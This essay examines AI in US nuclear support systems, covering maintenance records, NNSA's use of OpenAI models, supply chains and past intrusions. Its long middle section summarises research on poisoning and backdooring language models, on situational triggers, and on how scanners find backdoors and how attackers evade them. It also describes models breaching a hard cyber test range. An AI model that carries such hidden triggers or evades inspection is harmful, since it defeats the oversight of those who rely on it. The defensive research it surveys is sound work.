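Keeping records in 60 separate systems gives some accidental protection against a mistake that affects every missile. A false entry on one hard drive does not spread to the other 59 systems, and a technician who consults two of them may notice that they disagree. An AI agent that reconciles the records before anyone sees them could hide the disagreement. It would also put in one place a list of the parts that are wearing out across the whole force, which is what a spy would most like to know.

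The Air Force tests its missiles independently of its records by taking some out of service, removing the warheads and launching the missiles from California. Davis warned that these tests are getting harder to sustain because test assemblies are becoming scarce and the launch facilities are more than 50 years old. The tests could reveal an error that the AI agent had copied into every record, so the case for the agent would be stronger if they were sure to continue.

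Consolidation also happens on a small scale and without AI. Davis praised a graduate of a coding programme for airmen who replaced many outdated trackers with a single application, the Nuclear Operations Centralized System. It saves more than 10,000 working hours a year. Many people presumably now depend on it, though few diagrams of nuclear command would include it.

### Warheads that nobody can test

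The clearest case of advanced commercial AI in American nuclear work is at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that designs and maintains warheads. In August 2025, NNSA announced that Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running reasoning models from OpenAI (NNSA, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine and use it to study, among other things, how plutonium ages.

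The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its confidence in a warhead depends on simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, inspections of warheads taken from the stockpile, and data from old tests. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes NNSA using AI to build a "digital twin" of a weapon, a detailed computer model that engineers use to study ageing and performance. Such work informs the reliability figure in the Pentagon's formula for damage expectancy. An error in this work could apply to every warhead of the same design, which makes it a possible common-mode failure even though the computer is not connected to any weapon.

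The memo nonetheless ranks this use as less risky than AI in warning or decision support. Its main concern is that a poorly secured model might leak weapon designs. The ranking makes sense because plutonium ages over decades, so the laboratories have time to compare a surprising result with older codes and fresh experiments, while a warning officer has only minutes to judge an alert. The comparison only helps if the laboratories keep the older methods and the people who understand them, and don't use one AI model for both the prediction and the check.

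NNSA's laboratories have also started to use AI in design work. NNSA (2026) announced a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide, which the laboratories designed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. The agency said the approach cost one-fifteenth as much as traditional manufacturing and was seven times as fast. It called the vehicle a proof of concept and did not describe it as a warhead.

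The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 to build an AI platform for science on the Energy Department's computers, will bring more AI into nuclear weapons work. Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One would use AI to search the archive of weapons tests and experiments, parts of which survive only as handwritten notes and film. Another would schedule and steer experiments automatically, and a third would speed up the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, told the magazine that "AI is just another way of doing computers", and described many possible uses between correcting a memo's grammar and deciding to launch. The article places the Genesis plans somewhere between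 those extremes. NNSA was already using AI in its warhead modernisation by autumn 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported after a Senate hearing for the nominee to run its defence programmes.

### Russia, China, Britain and France

Nearly all of this evidence comes from American hearings, contract notices and press releases. Other nuclear states publish much less, so apparent differences between countries mostly reflect how much each one discloses. SIPRI's finding that all nine nuclear states are investing in military AI does not show which of them have put it into nuclear systems.

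Scharre and Depp note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made similar statements earlier, and Russia is the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that has not. These statements concern the decision to use a weapon, so a government could honour one and still have AI in its radars, spare-parts databases and warhead simulations. The 2025 workshop held one of its four discussions on China, with two academic experts, but the summary of its findings names no Chinese system. The main question it records is whether anything China did should change American plans.

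Russia's best-known automated nuclear systems are Poseidon, a nuclear-armed drone, and Perimeter, a Cold War system for passing on launch orders if an attack kills the leadership. Public accounts say Perimeter follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning. Neither system is evidence about Russian maintenance software or suppliers.

British submarines carry Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, so an AI tool that the Americans used to maintain those missiles would affect both countries' forces. France builds its own missiles and warheads, so American tools would not affect its forces in this way. Both conclusions are inferences from who supplies each country's missiles.

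Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that, when evidence is lacking, states may assume the worst about a rival, for example that it has connected automatic launch to its warning system. American openness makes Russia or China less likely to make that mistake about the United States. That openness also shows their intelligence services that the records for Minuteman III are held on about 60 systems and that a contractor will soon be connecting them.

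### The companies behind the systems

One computer, Venado, relies on several outside suppliers. Its model comes from OpenAI, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine around 2,560 combined processors from Nvidia, which designs its chips and has them made in Taiwan. The staff are also mostly outsiders, since NNSA depends on contractors to maintain the stockpile, as GAO observed in a recent report on NNSA's research facilities.

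A classified network keeps outsiders away from the finished system. It gives much less protection against problems introduced earlier, while OpenAI was training the model or a factory was making the chips. Ken Thompson's compiler, for example, would have inserted its backdoor into programs even on an isolated computer.

The land-based missiles have their own chain of companies. The defence contractor BAE has held the main support contract since 2013, and the Air Force has committed $2.1 billion under it, according to Washington Technology's *Air Force charts new path to recompete nuclear missile support work* (2026). The contract ends in July 2027, and the Air Force plans to offer the computer support as a separate job, so another firm may soon run the help desk and the documentation. Air, a smaller company formerly called Govini, won $31 million in 2026 to map the missiles' suppliers and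 find the gaps. ExecutiveBiz quotes its chief executive, who has an interest in the matter, as saying that "fragmented systems and opaque supply chains" hobble the missile force, and the Air Force presumably agrees to some extent, since it is paying for the mapping.

AI adds another layer to the supply chain. Fujimoto and Benz point out that large defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to build military tools on commercial models. The government may have a contract with the defence firm but none with the company that trained the model. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, most people who build advanced models do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

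### Two intrusions at the weapons agency

Attackers have twice reached NNSA through commercial software in recent years, and neither case involved AI.

The first intrusion came through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the machines SolarWinds used to compile its software. They installed a program that waited for a compilation to begin, swapped in an altered source file, and put the original back afterwards. This was close to Thompson's trick, and programmers who read the company's source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then sent out the result as a routine update, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. NNSA was among the agencies affected. The Energy Department said that December that it had found the malicious software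 only on business networks, and that its essential national security work had not suffered.

The second came in July 2025 through SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents. Attackers had found a flaw that had no fix yet. Microsoft named three Chinese groups that were exploiting flaws in the program as early as 7 July (Salem, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, 2025). NNSA was one of hundreds of victims. An Energy Department spokesman confirmed the breach (Cyber Daily, *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation*, 2025). A person with knowledge of the matter said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been lost (Bloomberg Law, *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025).

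According to beSpacific's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, the department said the breach affected "a very small number of systems". It credited good security and its earlier move of much of its work to Microsoft's cloud service. This explanation is plausible because the flaw affected copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers. It also means that one Microsoft product protected the department from a fault in another. With so much work moved to the cloud service, a flaw there would put more of it at risk at once.

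Both cases support a modest version of the argument about supporting systems. Foreign intruders attacked products used by thousands of other organisations, and through them got into the office networks of the agency that maintains American warheads. There is no public evidence that they reached a weapon, a warhead design or a command network. But an agency's statement that it knows of no further damage does not prove there was none, especially when the SolarWinds intruders took such care to stay hidden in the company's own software.

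In September 2022, between the two intrusions, GAO auditors reported that NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted six basic practices for managing cyber risk. NNSA required the contractors that run its sites to oversee their subcontractors' security, but the contractors' efforts were mixed, and three of the seven did not believe their contracts required it. A contractor that does not check its subcontractors' security will have trouble finding out which of them have since started using an AI company's model, or what data they have given it.

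## Why learned software is hard to vouch for

Suppose one of those contractors does check, and finds that a subcontractor has built an AI model into the program it uses to track parts. With ordinary software, the contractor could ask for the source code and pay somebody to read it. But a model comes as a file of numbers, often billions of them, and an engineer would learn almost nothing from reading it.

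Avin and Amadae based their second premise on this difference, which they described in a few sentences in 2019. Researchers have since tested the premise a good deal, mostly on language models (programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word). They have rarely tested it on anything nuclear, at least in public.

### What an inspector has to go on

A handwritten program for detecting missiles on radar might count anything above a certain height and speed as a missile, and an engineer who thought the speed threshold too low could raise it. In a trained model, the same knowledge is spread across the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, explains that a person can, at least in principle, follow conventional code from input to output, but that people generally cannot turn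 a large model's parameters back into rules they understand. The article adds that machine learning is fundamentally statistics, so a model's output can show which things tend to occur together but not why a conclusion is true.

An inspector who cannot read a model's rules has to rely on tests, but there are far more possible inputs than anyone could test. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^784 forms, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Testers therefore take samples. If a model passes all *N* tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet, they can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in *N*. Showing a failure rate below one in a million at that confidence takes about three million tests, which is often feasible.

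But an adversary doesn't pick situations at random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can measure the program's accuracy on a sample of customers, but this will miss errors on inputs that are rare among its customers, and the company can plant errors on exactly those inputs.

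The model also changes when developers retrain it, for example because the military has bought a new radar. Reviewers of ordinary code can compare the old and new versions line by line. But retraining can change all of a model's parameters at once, so the old model's good test record is weak evidence that the new one will perform well.

Nuclear warning poses a further difficulty because nobody has recorded a nuclear first strike. A model can learn what a single rocket looks like from the plentiful data on missile tests, space launches and conventional barrages, but developers have to simulate the data for a mass attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data that a real attack would produce.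 This probably goes too far, since the radar sites were reporting no attack and a program connected directly to them would have received their reports too. But developers would have had to train the program on simulated attacks, and the simulation that reached NORAD's screens that morning might have resembled the program's training examples more closely than a real attack would.

Models also learn unintended patterns from their data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) calls these "natural trojans" and gives the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on tampered models started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. In one exploratory test, the researchers examined a model that sorts satellite images into categories. Its performance on the category "military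 facility" was markedly different for images taken between eight and nine in the morning. It also made significantly fewer errors in a band of longitudes that includes Moscow and Tehran. A rival who discovered such a pattern could use it to decide when and where to move a missile launcher, without tampering with the model.

### Inputs made to fool a model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong, often by a change too slight for a person to notice. Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that several years of heavy research had produced no robust solution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which large changes to an input barely change the model's output. A missile-warning model might overlook a real missile because of a small change in how it appears to the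 sensor, or it might mistake something quite unlike a missile for one.

Decoys are much older than machine learning, and a rival can also stay below a hand-written threshold. But the people who wrote the threshold know what an enemy would have to do to get under it, while the owners of a learned model may not know what would fool it. Fooling such a model is still much harder than altering a picture on a computer, because the attacker has to control what a distant sensor picks up and know a good deal about a classified model.

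One partial defence is to add random noise to each input before it reaches the model, so that a carefully chosen small change gets lost. Goldwasser and colleagues found that this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be. Another defence is to build the model with a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this mathematically guarantees robustness but restricts the model. The guarantee prevents small input changes from having large effects, but the model may still barely respond to a large change.

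### Two hundred and fifty documents

Data poisoning means planting bad examples in a model's training data. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Language models are tempting targets because developers train them on text from the public web, which anyone can add to.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption researchers used to make about large language models (LLMs), that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the training text, say 0.1%. If so, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes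 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how surprising a piece of text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, whereas 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

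The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a narrower task. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the backdoor worked about as well after they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Any user would notice sabotage that produces gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a planning tool give answers that are wrong but plausible. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but at a rate that varied in ways they could not explain. One version weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. Retraining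 may therefore remove a backdoor, but the owner can't be sure that it will.

The finding matters most for commercial models like the one from OpenAI at Los Alamos. If a model learns only from the military's own radar records, members of the public can't tamper with its training data. An attacker would need help from inside the military or a contractor that prepares the records, and Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied much less how practical this is.

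### Backdoors that no inspector could find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical examination would reveal.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The dishonest company adds a hidden check to the bank's model. If a loan application carries a valid signature, disguised as slight changes to details such as the last digits of the amount, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves like an honest model. A tester who can only submit applications and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the model's answer differs from an honest one's. This works with any model, provided that secure signatures exist, as much of internet security already assumes. An inspector who could examine the model's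 internal workings might still notice the added check.

The second construction defeats even an inspector who has the full model and all its training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers from which the procedure starts. Write *h* for the classifier that honest training produces. Dishonest training produces a classifier *g* and a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any input *x* and find a very similar input *x′* such that

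*g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*)

where +1 and −1 stand for the two possible answers. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can tell *g* from *h* appreciably better than by guessing. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, each with a single hidden layer. They showed that anyone who could find the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one type, the problem involves high-dimensional lattices, which are also the basis of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. For the other, the problem is finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

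Bogdanov and colleagues pointed out that the lattice version gave the backdoor's owner no special power, because an outsider without the key could alter inputs at least as effectively. In July 2026 they published a stronger result for networks with many layers. Their backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small edge over guessing. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, that edge is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring slower-growing factors. The owner's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*). Strong compression therefore makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful.

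This proof also requires that the first layer consist of fixed random numbers, that the later layers respond to changes within set limits, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a bounded range, like pixel values in a digital image. Commercial language models have no such first layer. The theorems show that no general method of inspection can exist, but they do not show that somebody could hide a backdoor in a particular warning system.

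They also assume that the attacker trains the model or controls its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, and proves that such an attacker cannot get the same protection. Suppose the attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. The trained model responds to triggers and ignores everything else, so checking whether it responds to an input applies the rule to that input. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from 1,000 examples, and a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it too. This means the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

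Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the rule was built to be as hard as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender's main problem is getting the examples. Kaneko suggests deliberately trying to break the model, or analyzing incidents afterward. A commercial chatbot with millions of users might produce some incidents to analyze. But if a rival had saved its trigger for the opening hour of a war, a nuclear command would have no incidents to learn from until it was too late. A nuclear state therefore has more reason to fear its model's supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, than a stranger who plants text on the web, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't justify dismissing the stranger.

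### Searching for the trigger

For most real models, the theorems neither prove that a backdoor can stay hidden nor guarantee that a search will find it. Teams in TrojAI, the largest attempt to search for backdoors, used two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. This is quick and works best on small models when the examiner has clean ones for comparison, but it works much less well on large models. The other method, trigger inversion, runs the model and works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. Reese and colleagues thought it arguably the most successful approach, though it needs far more computing.

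They were pessimistic about language models, which they called a "security crisis" because the possible inputs are so numerous. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a figure for the scale. One small language model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A trigger four tokens long could be any of about six billion billion combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would take about 185,000 years to try them all.

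Searchers can do better by looking for traces that a backdoor leaves. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), published soon after the TrojAI report, presents a scanner for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three traces that the scanner uses. First, a model with a backdoor tends to memorise the poisoned examples, and an examiner can get it to repeat fragments of them. Second, when the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the input, and its output becomes much more predictable. Third, parts of the trigger often work as well as the whole, so the examiner does not have to guess it exactly.

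*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five. If an inspector starts with a 1% suspicion that a model has a backdoor of this type, a clean scan lowers it to about 0.12%. That is a real gain for little effort, but it is still far from the one in 20,000 that a government would need for each part in the hypothetical chain of 200 components. Microsoft itself warns that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure computer code, and that it needs the model's files, which companies that sell access over the internet do not hand out.

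In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of the memorisation on which Microsoft's scanner depends. They proposed instead training a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts never set off the backdoor, so the copy does not learn it, and the two models diverge when a prompt comes near the trigger. One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When they ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how far the models diverged, the related groups came near the top. The ranking scored 0.74, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. For a backdoor triggered by a meaningless code word, the score was 0.34. The researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to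 the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a rare pattern in radar data.

Khilar's detection method examines only a model's parameters and never runs the model. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, though in models far smaller than commercial ones. Khilar then showed that an attacker who knew the method could train the model to hide the sign it relies on, and the backdoor still worked every time. In contrast, Haselhorst and colleagues could not evade their own detector without weakening the backdoor. But they tried only one obvious attack, and a foreign intelligence service could spend years on the problem.

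A saboteur of nuclear systems would also have little reason to use a code word, because a trigger that responds to a situation, such as a crisis in a certain region, would activate by itself at the right moment. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example "the year is 2028", given knowledge of the harmful action. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

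Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. The TrojAI researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For half the backdoors they tried, the detectors scored 0.993 or more. They had trained the detectors on examples of the trigger, which an inspector would lack, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites similar results from detectors that had never seen it. If such a detector on a warning system raised an alert, officers would know to stop trusting their screen, possibly in the middle of an attack. That is better than believing a false screen, but it would leave them with one fewer source of warning.

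### Nobody could read all the old software either

Nuclear forces have never had software that meets the standard applied here to learned software. NORAD's warning software was far too long for anyone to read and hold in mind, and the false alarm of 1979 was never fully explained. A military that buys a finished program without its source code can't vouch for it much better than it could for a model. Even the source code would not have revealed the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* accordingly treats machine learning as one more way of programming the same computers.

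On this view, the second premise describes a difference of degree, which seems right for inspection. The difference is larger for repair. NORAD's engineers dealt with the faulty filler messages of 1980 by changing them, and could leave the rest of the system alone. Reese and colleagues report that nobody knows how to remove a backdoor from a model with certainty and without damaging its normal performance. Existing methods reduce the danger, but the owner can't be sure that nothing remains.

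A better reply is that people often do not need to vouch for the model, because they can check its answers. If a model proposes a route for a cruise missile, an ordinary program can confirm that the missile has enough fuel and won't hit a hill. If it predicts that a part will fail, a technician can remove the part and inspect it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* rates a use as lower risk if, among other things, people have time to review the output, can tell clearly whether it is right, and can isolate the system when it fails. Much maintenance and warhead research meets these conditions, so opacity matters less there than the second premise suggests.

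Early warning leaves too little time to check a model's output. Summaries of intelligence are hard to check because the only sure way is to read the originals, which the model was supposed to save people from doing. For such uses, the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes testing in conditions as close as possible to real service, with sensitive military data, simulated attacks on the system, and operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. These trials would catch many ordinary failures, but they would not reveal a trigger that none of the testers thought of.

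### What a mathematical proof can settle

Formal verification can give conventional code a kind of assurance that no amount of testing can. Engineers specify mathematically what a program must do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. A second program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof. Avin and Amadae mention in passing that such methods can guarantee that parts of a system are free of specific kinds of vulnerability.

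The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code match their specification. The work took about 20 person-years. In a later US military project, hackers started with control of one part of a helicopter's computer, which ran seL4, and failed to break into the rest. Most software has not been proved correct in this way because the work takes too long. AI should change that, because it can now write long proofs, and a proof checker tests every step the same way, whoever wrote it. A government could then trust code that an AI system had both written and proved, as long as people had read the specification and had good reason to trust the checker.

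Proofs about code assume that the hardware works, and they can't show that the designers asked for the right thing. The false alarms at NORAD illustrate both limits. A proof that test data could never reach the live display might well have prevented the 1979 alarm, if somebody had thought to put that requirement in the specification. In June 1980 a chip failed, and the designers had deliberately given the filler messages the format of an attack warning. A proof that the code followed their design would have succeeded, but it wouldn't have prevented the false alarm.

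Mathematical proofs help least with the learned parts of a system. Researchers can prove narrow facts about a model, for example that no change to its input below a certain size will alter its answer. To prove that a model recognises missile attacks, they would first need an exact definition of what a missile attack looks like to the sensors. Developers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot write such a definition.

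Software that has been proved correct can still limit what a model can do. The Air Force could run its maintenance agent for Minuteman III inside software proved to let the agent read the 60 sets of records but never change them. The proof would not cover the accuracy of the agent's reports, so if the agent reported that a worn part was sound, a technician would have to open the missile to find the mistake.

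## AI-assisted attacks on supporting systems, and how they can be misread

A government could avoid the problems of learned software by not using any, but rivals could still use AI to look for a way into its supporting systems. The third premise is that AI makes such attacks easier.

### Two imaginary campaigns

Avin and Amadae illustrate the premise with two campaigns by country A against the nuclear forces of country B. They keep both general because working out the real costs would require classified information.

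In one campaign, A wants to be able to monitor or disrupt many of B's supporting systems. It first sifts through purchasing, budget and shipping records, most of them irrelevant, to learn what equipment B has. If it can, it becomes a supplier of parts. It then looks for flaws in the equipment's software and prepares to exploit them in ways B will struggle to notice or trace. A could do all of this without AI, but AI lets it target more systems with fewer trained staff and less risk of discovery.

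The other campaign targets people. The attack surface of a nuclear force, meaning all the points where an attacker can interact with it, includes the politicians who vote on its budget, the contractors who maintain it, the officers who plan for a crisis and the students who might one day work there. A finds out what these people believe and whom they listen to, then tries out messages and keeps the ones that work. A might send cautious people accounts of past nuclear accidents, tell people who dislike public spending how much the weapons cost, and arrange better job offers for promising recruits. A may want to deprive B's forces of money and talent, or to make B's leaders less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with a nuclear strike.

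Avin and Amadae give no example of an influence campaign like this succeeding, and it would be hard to recognise one that did, because much of what A sent out would be true. A senator who read about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and then voted against a new missile might have been manipulated by a foreign state, or might just have learned something. The effect on safety is also mixed, since leaders who hesitate over ambiguous warnings are less likely to start a war by accident.

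### What a lower price changes

Avin and Amadae call a system "effectively secure" if attacking it takes more money or risk than an attacker will accept. For instance, an attacker has to corrupt two people if both are needed to arm a weapon, and has to physically reach a network that has no outside connections. Breaking encryption can require more computing power than anyone has, but nobody can guarantee that level of security beyond narrow tasks, let alone for everything a nuclear force depends on. AI could reduce the money or risk an attack requires until a system became "effectively insecure" without any change to its design.

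If an attempt on any one of the 200 hypothetical components has an independent 1% chance of success, A has about an 87% chance of getting into at least one by trying them all. If each attempt takes a skilled team and costs, say, $100,000, the campaign costs $20 million. If AI can make each attempt for $200, the campaign costs $40,000. A great power could afford either sum, so it gains more from needing fewer experts than from saving money. The lower price matters most for smaller states. Avin and Amadae point out that a cyber force already takes far less money and talent than a credible nuclear deterrent, which means many more governments could interfere in a nuclear rivalry than could build a deterrent of their own.

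Each attempt also gives B a chance to notice. If B has a 5% chance of detecting each one, it will almost certainly detect at least one of the 200. Attacks that are easy to launch are much less useful against a nuclear power if it is likely to notice them.

### Zero Energy

The evidence on how much effort a cyberattack takes changed quickly in 2026. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the hardest so far, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

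Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

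AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public from using these models for hacking, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal can do with them. But a government that trains its own models can leave such safeguards out. A bigger problem with applying the result to nuclear forces is that Zero Energy simulates a company's network.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attackers were also using AI, though with cruder tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had combined software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap AI models. The combination worked faster than a human intruder and searched more thoroughly. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored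 groups were using the most prominent of these tools.

The NCSC added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also called the activity noisy, and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. So the autumn attacks support Avin and Amadae's claim about speed and cost much better than their claim that AI will make attackers harder to discover.

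The NCSC's advice is only partly reassuring for a nuclear state. The agency can judge only the attacks it has seen, and an intelligence service that wanted access to a rival's command network would try harder to avoid detection. Good practice would probably have stopped most of the autumn's attackers. But Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and the NCSC had reviewed its design, and this did not stop the strongest model in the test.

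### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. In a speech for the NCSC's annual review in early November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. This fits the NCSC's later finding if the autumn's attackers mostly used old weaknesses that their victims had never fixed.

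A software fix protects only the organisations that install it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates, according to The Record. His colleague David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The balance could change in the longer run. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) raised the possibility that cyber technology would shift to favour defence, which would make command systems safer.

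Nuclear forces have some disadvantages in this race. Their engineers can't update a missile's guidance computer overnight, because they have to test the update first, and an isolated network doesn't receive updates automatically. A software company also won't find the flaws in a program that only one air force uses. But the air force has the source code, which an attacker would have to steal, and could use an AI model to examine it on a classified computer. This looks feasible, because Los Alamos already runs commercial models on such a computer.

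### Air gaps, odd equipment and secrecy

Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and secretly controlling them "cannot be overstated". Much of this difficulty comes from three obstacles, and AI affects each differently.

Isolation remains the most effective defense, because even a very capable model cannot send messages to a computer it has no connection to. Someone still has to carry something in or tamper with what the owner installs, as Russian intelligence did with SolarWinds's software updates.

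Unusual equipment used to be protected partly because few outsiders had learned how it worked. The models in the AISI test could experiment and make tools for the job, which weakens this protection. But they still need something to experiment on. In Zero Energy they could experiment on the target itself, but a spy who did that to a live missile-warning network would risk discovery.

Secrecy about designs probably weakens most over time, because it depends partly on nobody having the patience to assemble thousands of public documents, and AI is good at that work. A contract notice that mentions some 60 maintenance systems reveals little by itself, but it might reveal more to someone who had also read every job advertisement and budget request from the same base.

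All three obstacles protect the launch chain much better than the systems around it. A supplier's office network runs ordinary commercial software, connects to the internet and closely resembles the company network in AISI's test. The third premise is therefore most convincing for the peripheral systems that Avin and Amadae worry about. But an intruder in a parts database is still far from being able to stop a launch, and may do more harm through what the owner concludes after discovering the intrusion.

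### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

That risk is greatest where nuclear and conventional forces share a system. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles and also help defences intercept conventional ones, so an enemy in a conventional war would have good reasons to attack them. Acton calls this an "incidental attack", because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect. He says the danger is growing because conventional and cyber weapons threaten more of these systems, militaries plan to attack them, and the United States relies more on shared equipment while keeping fewer spares.

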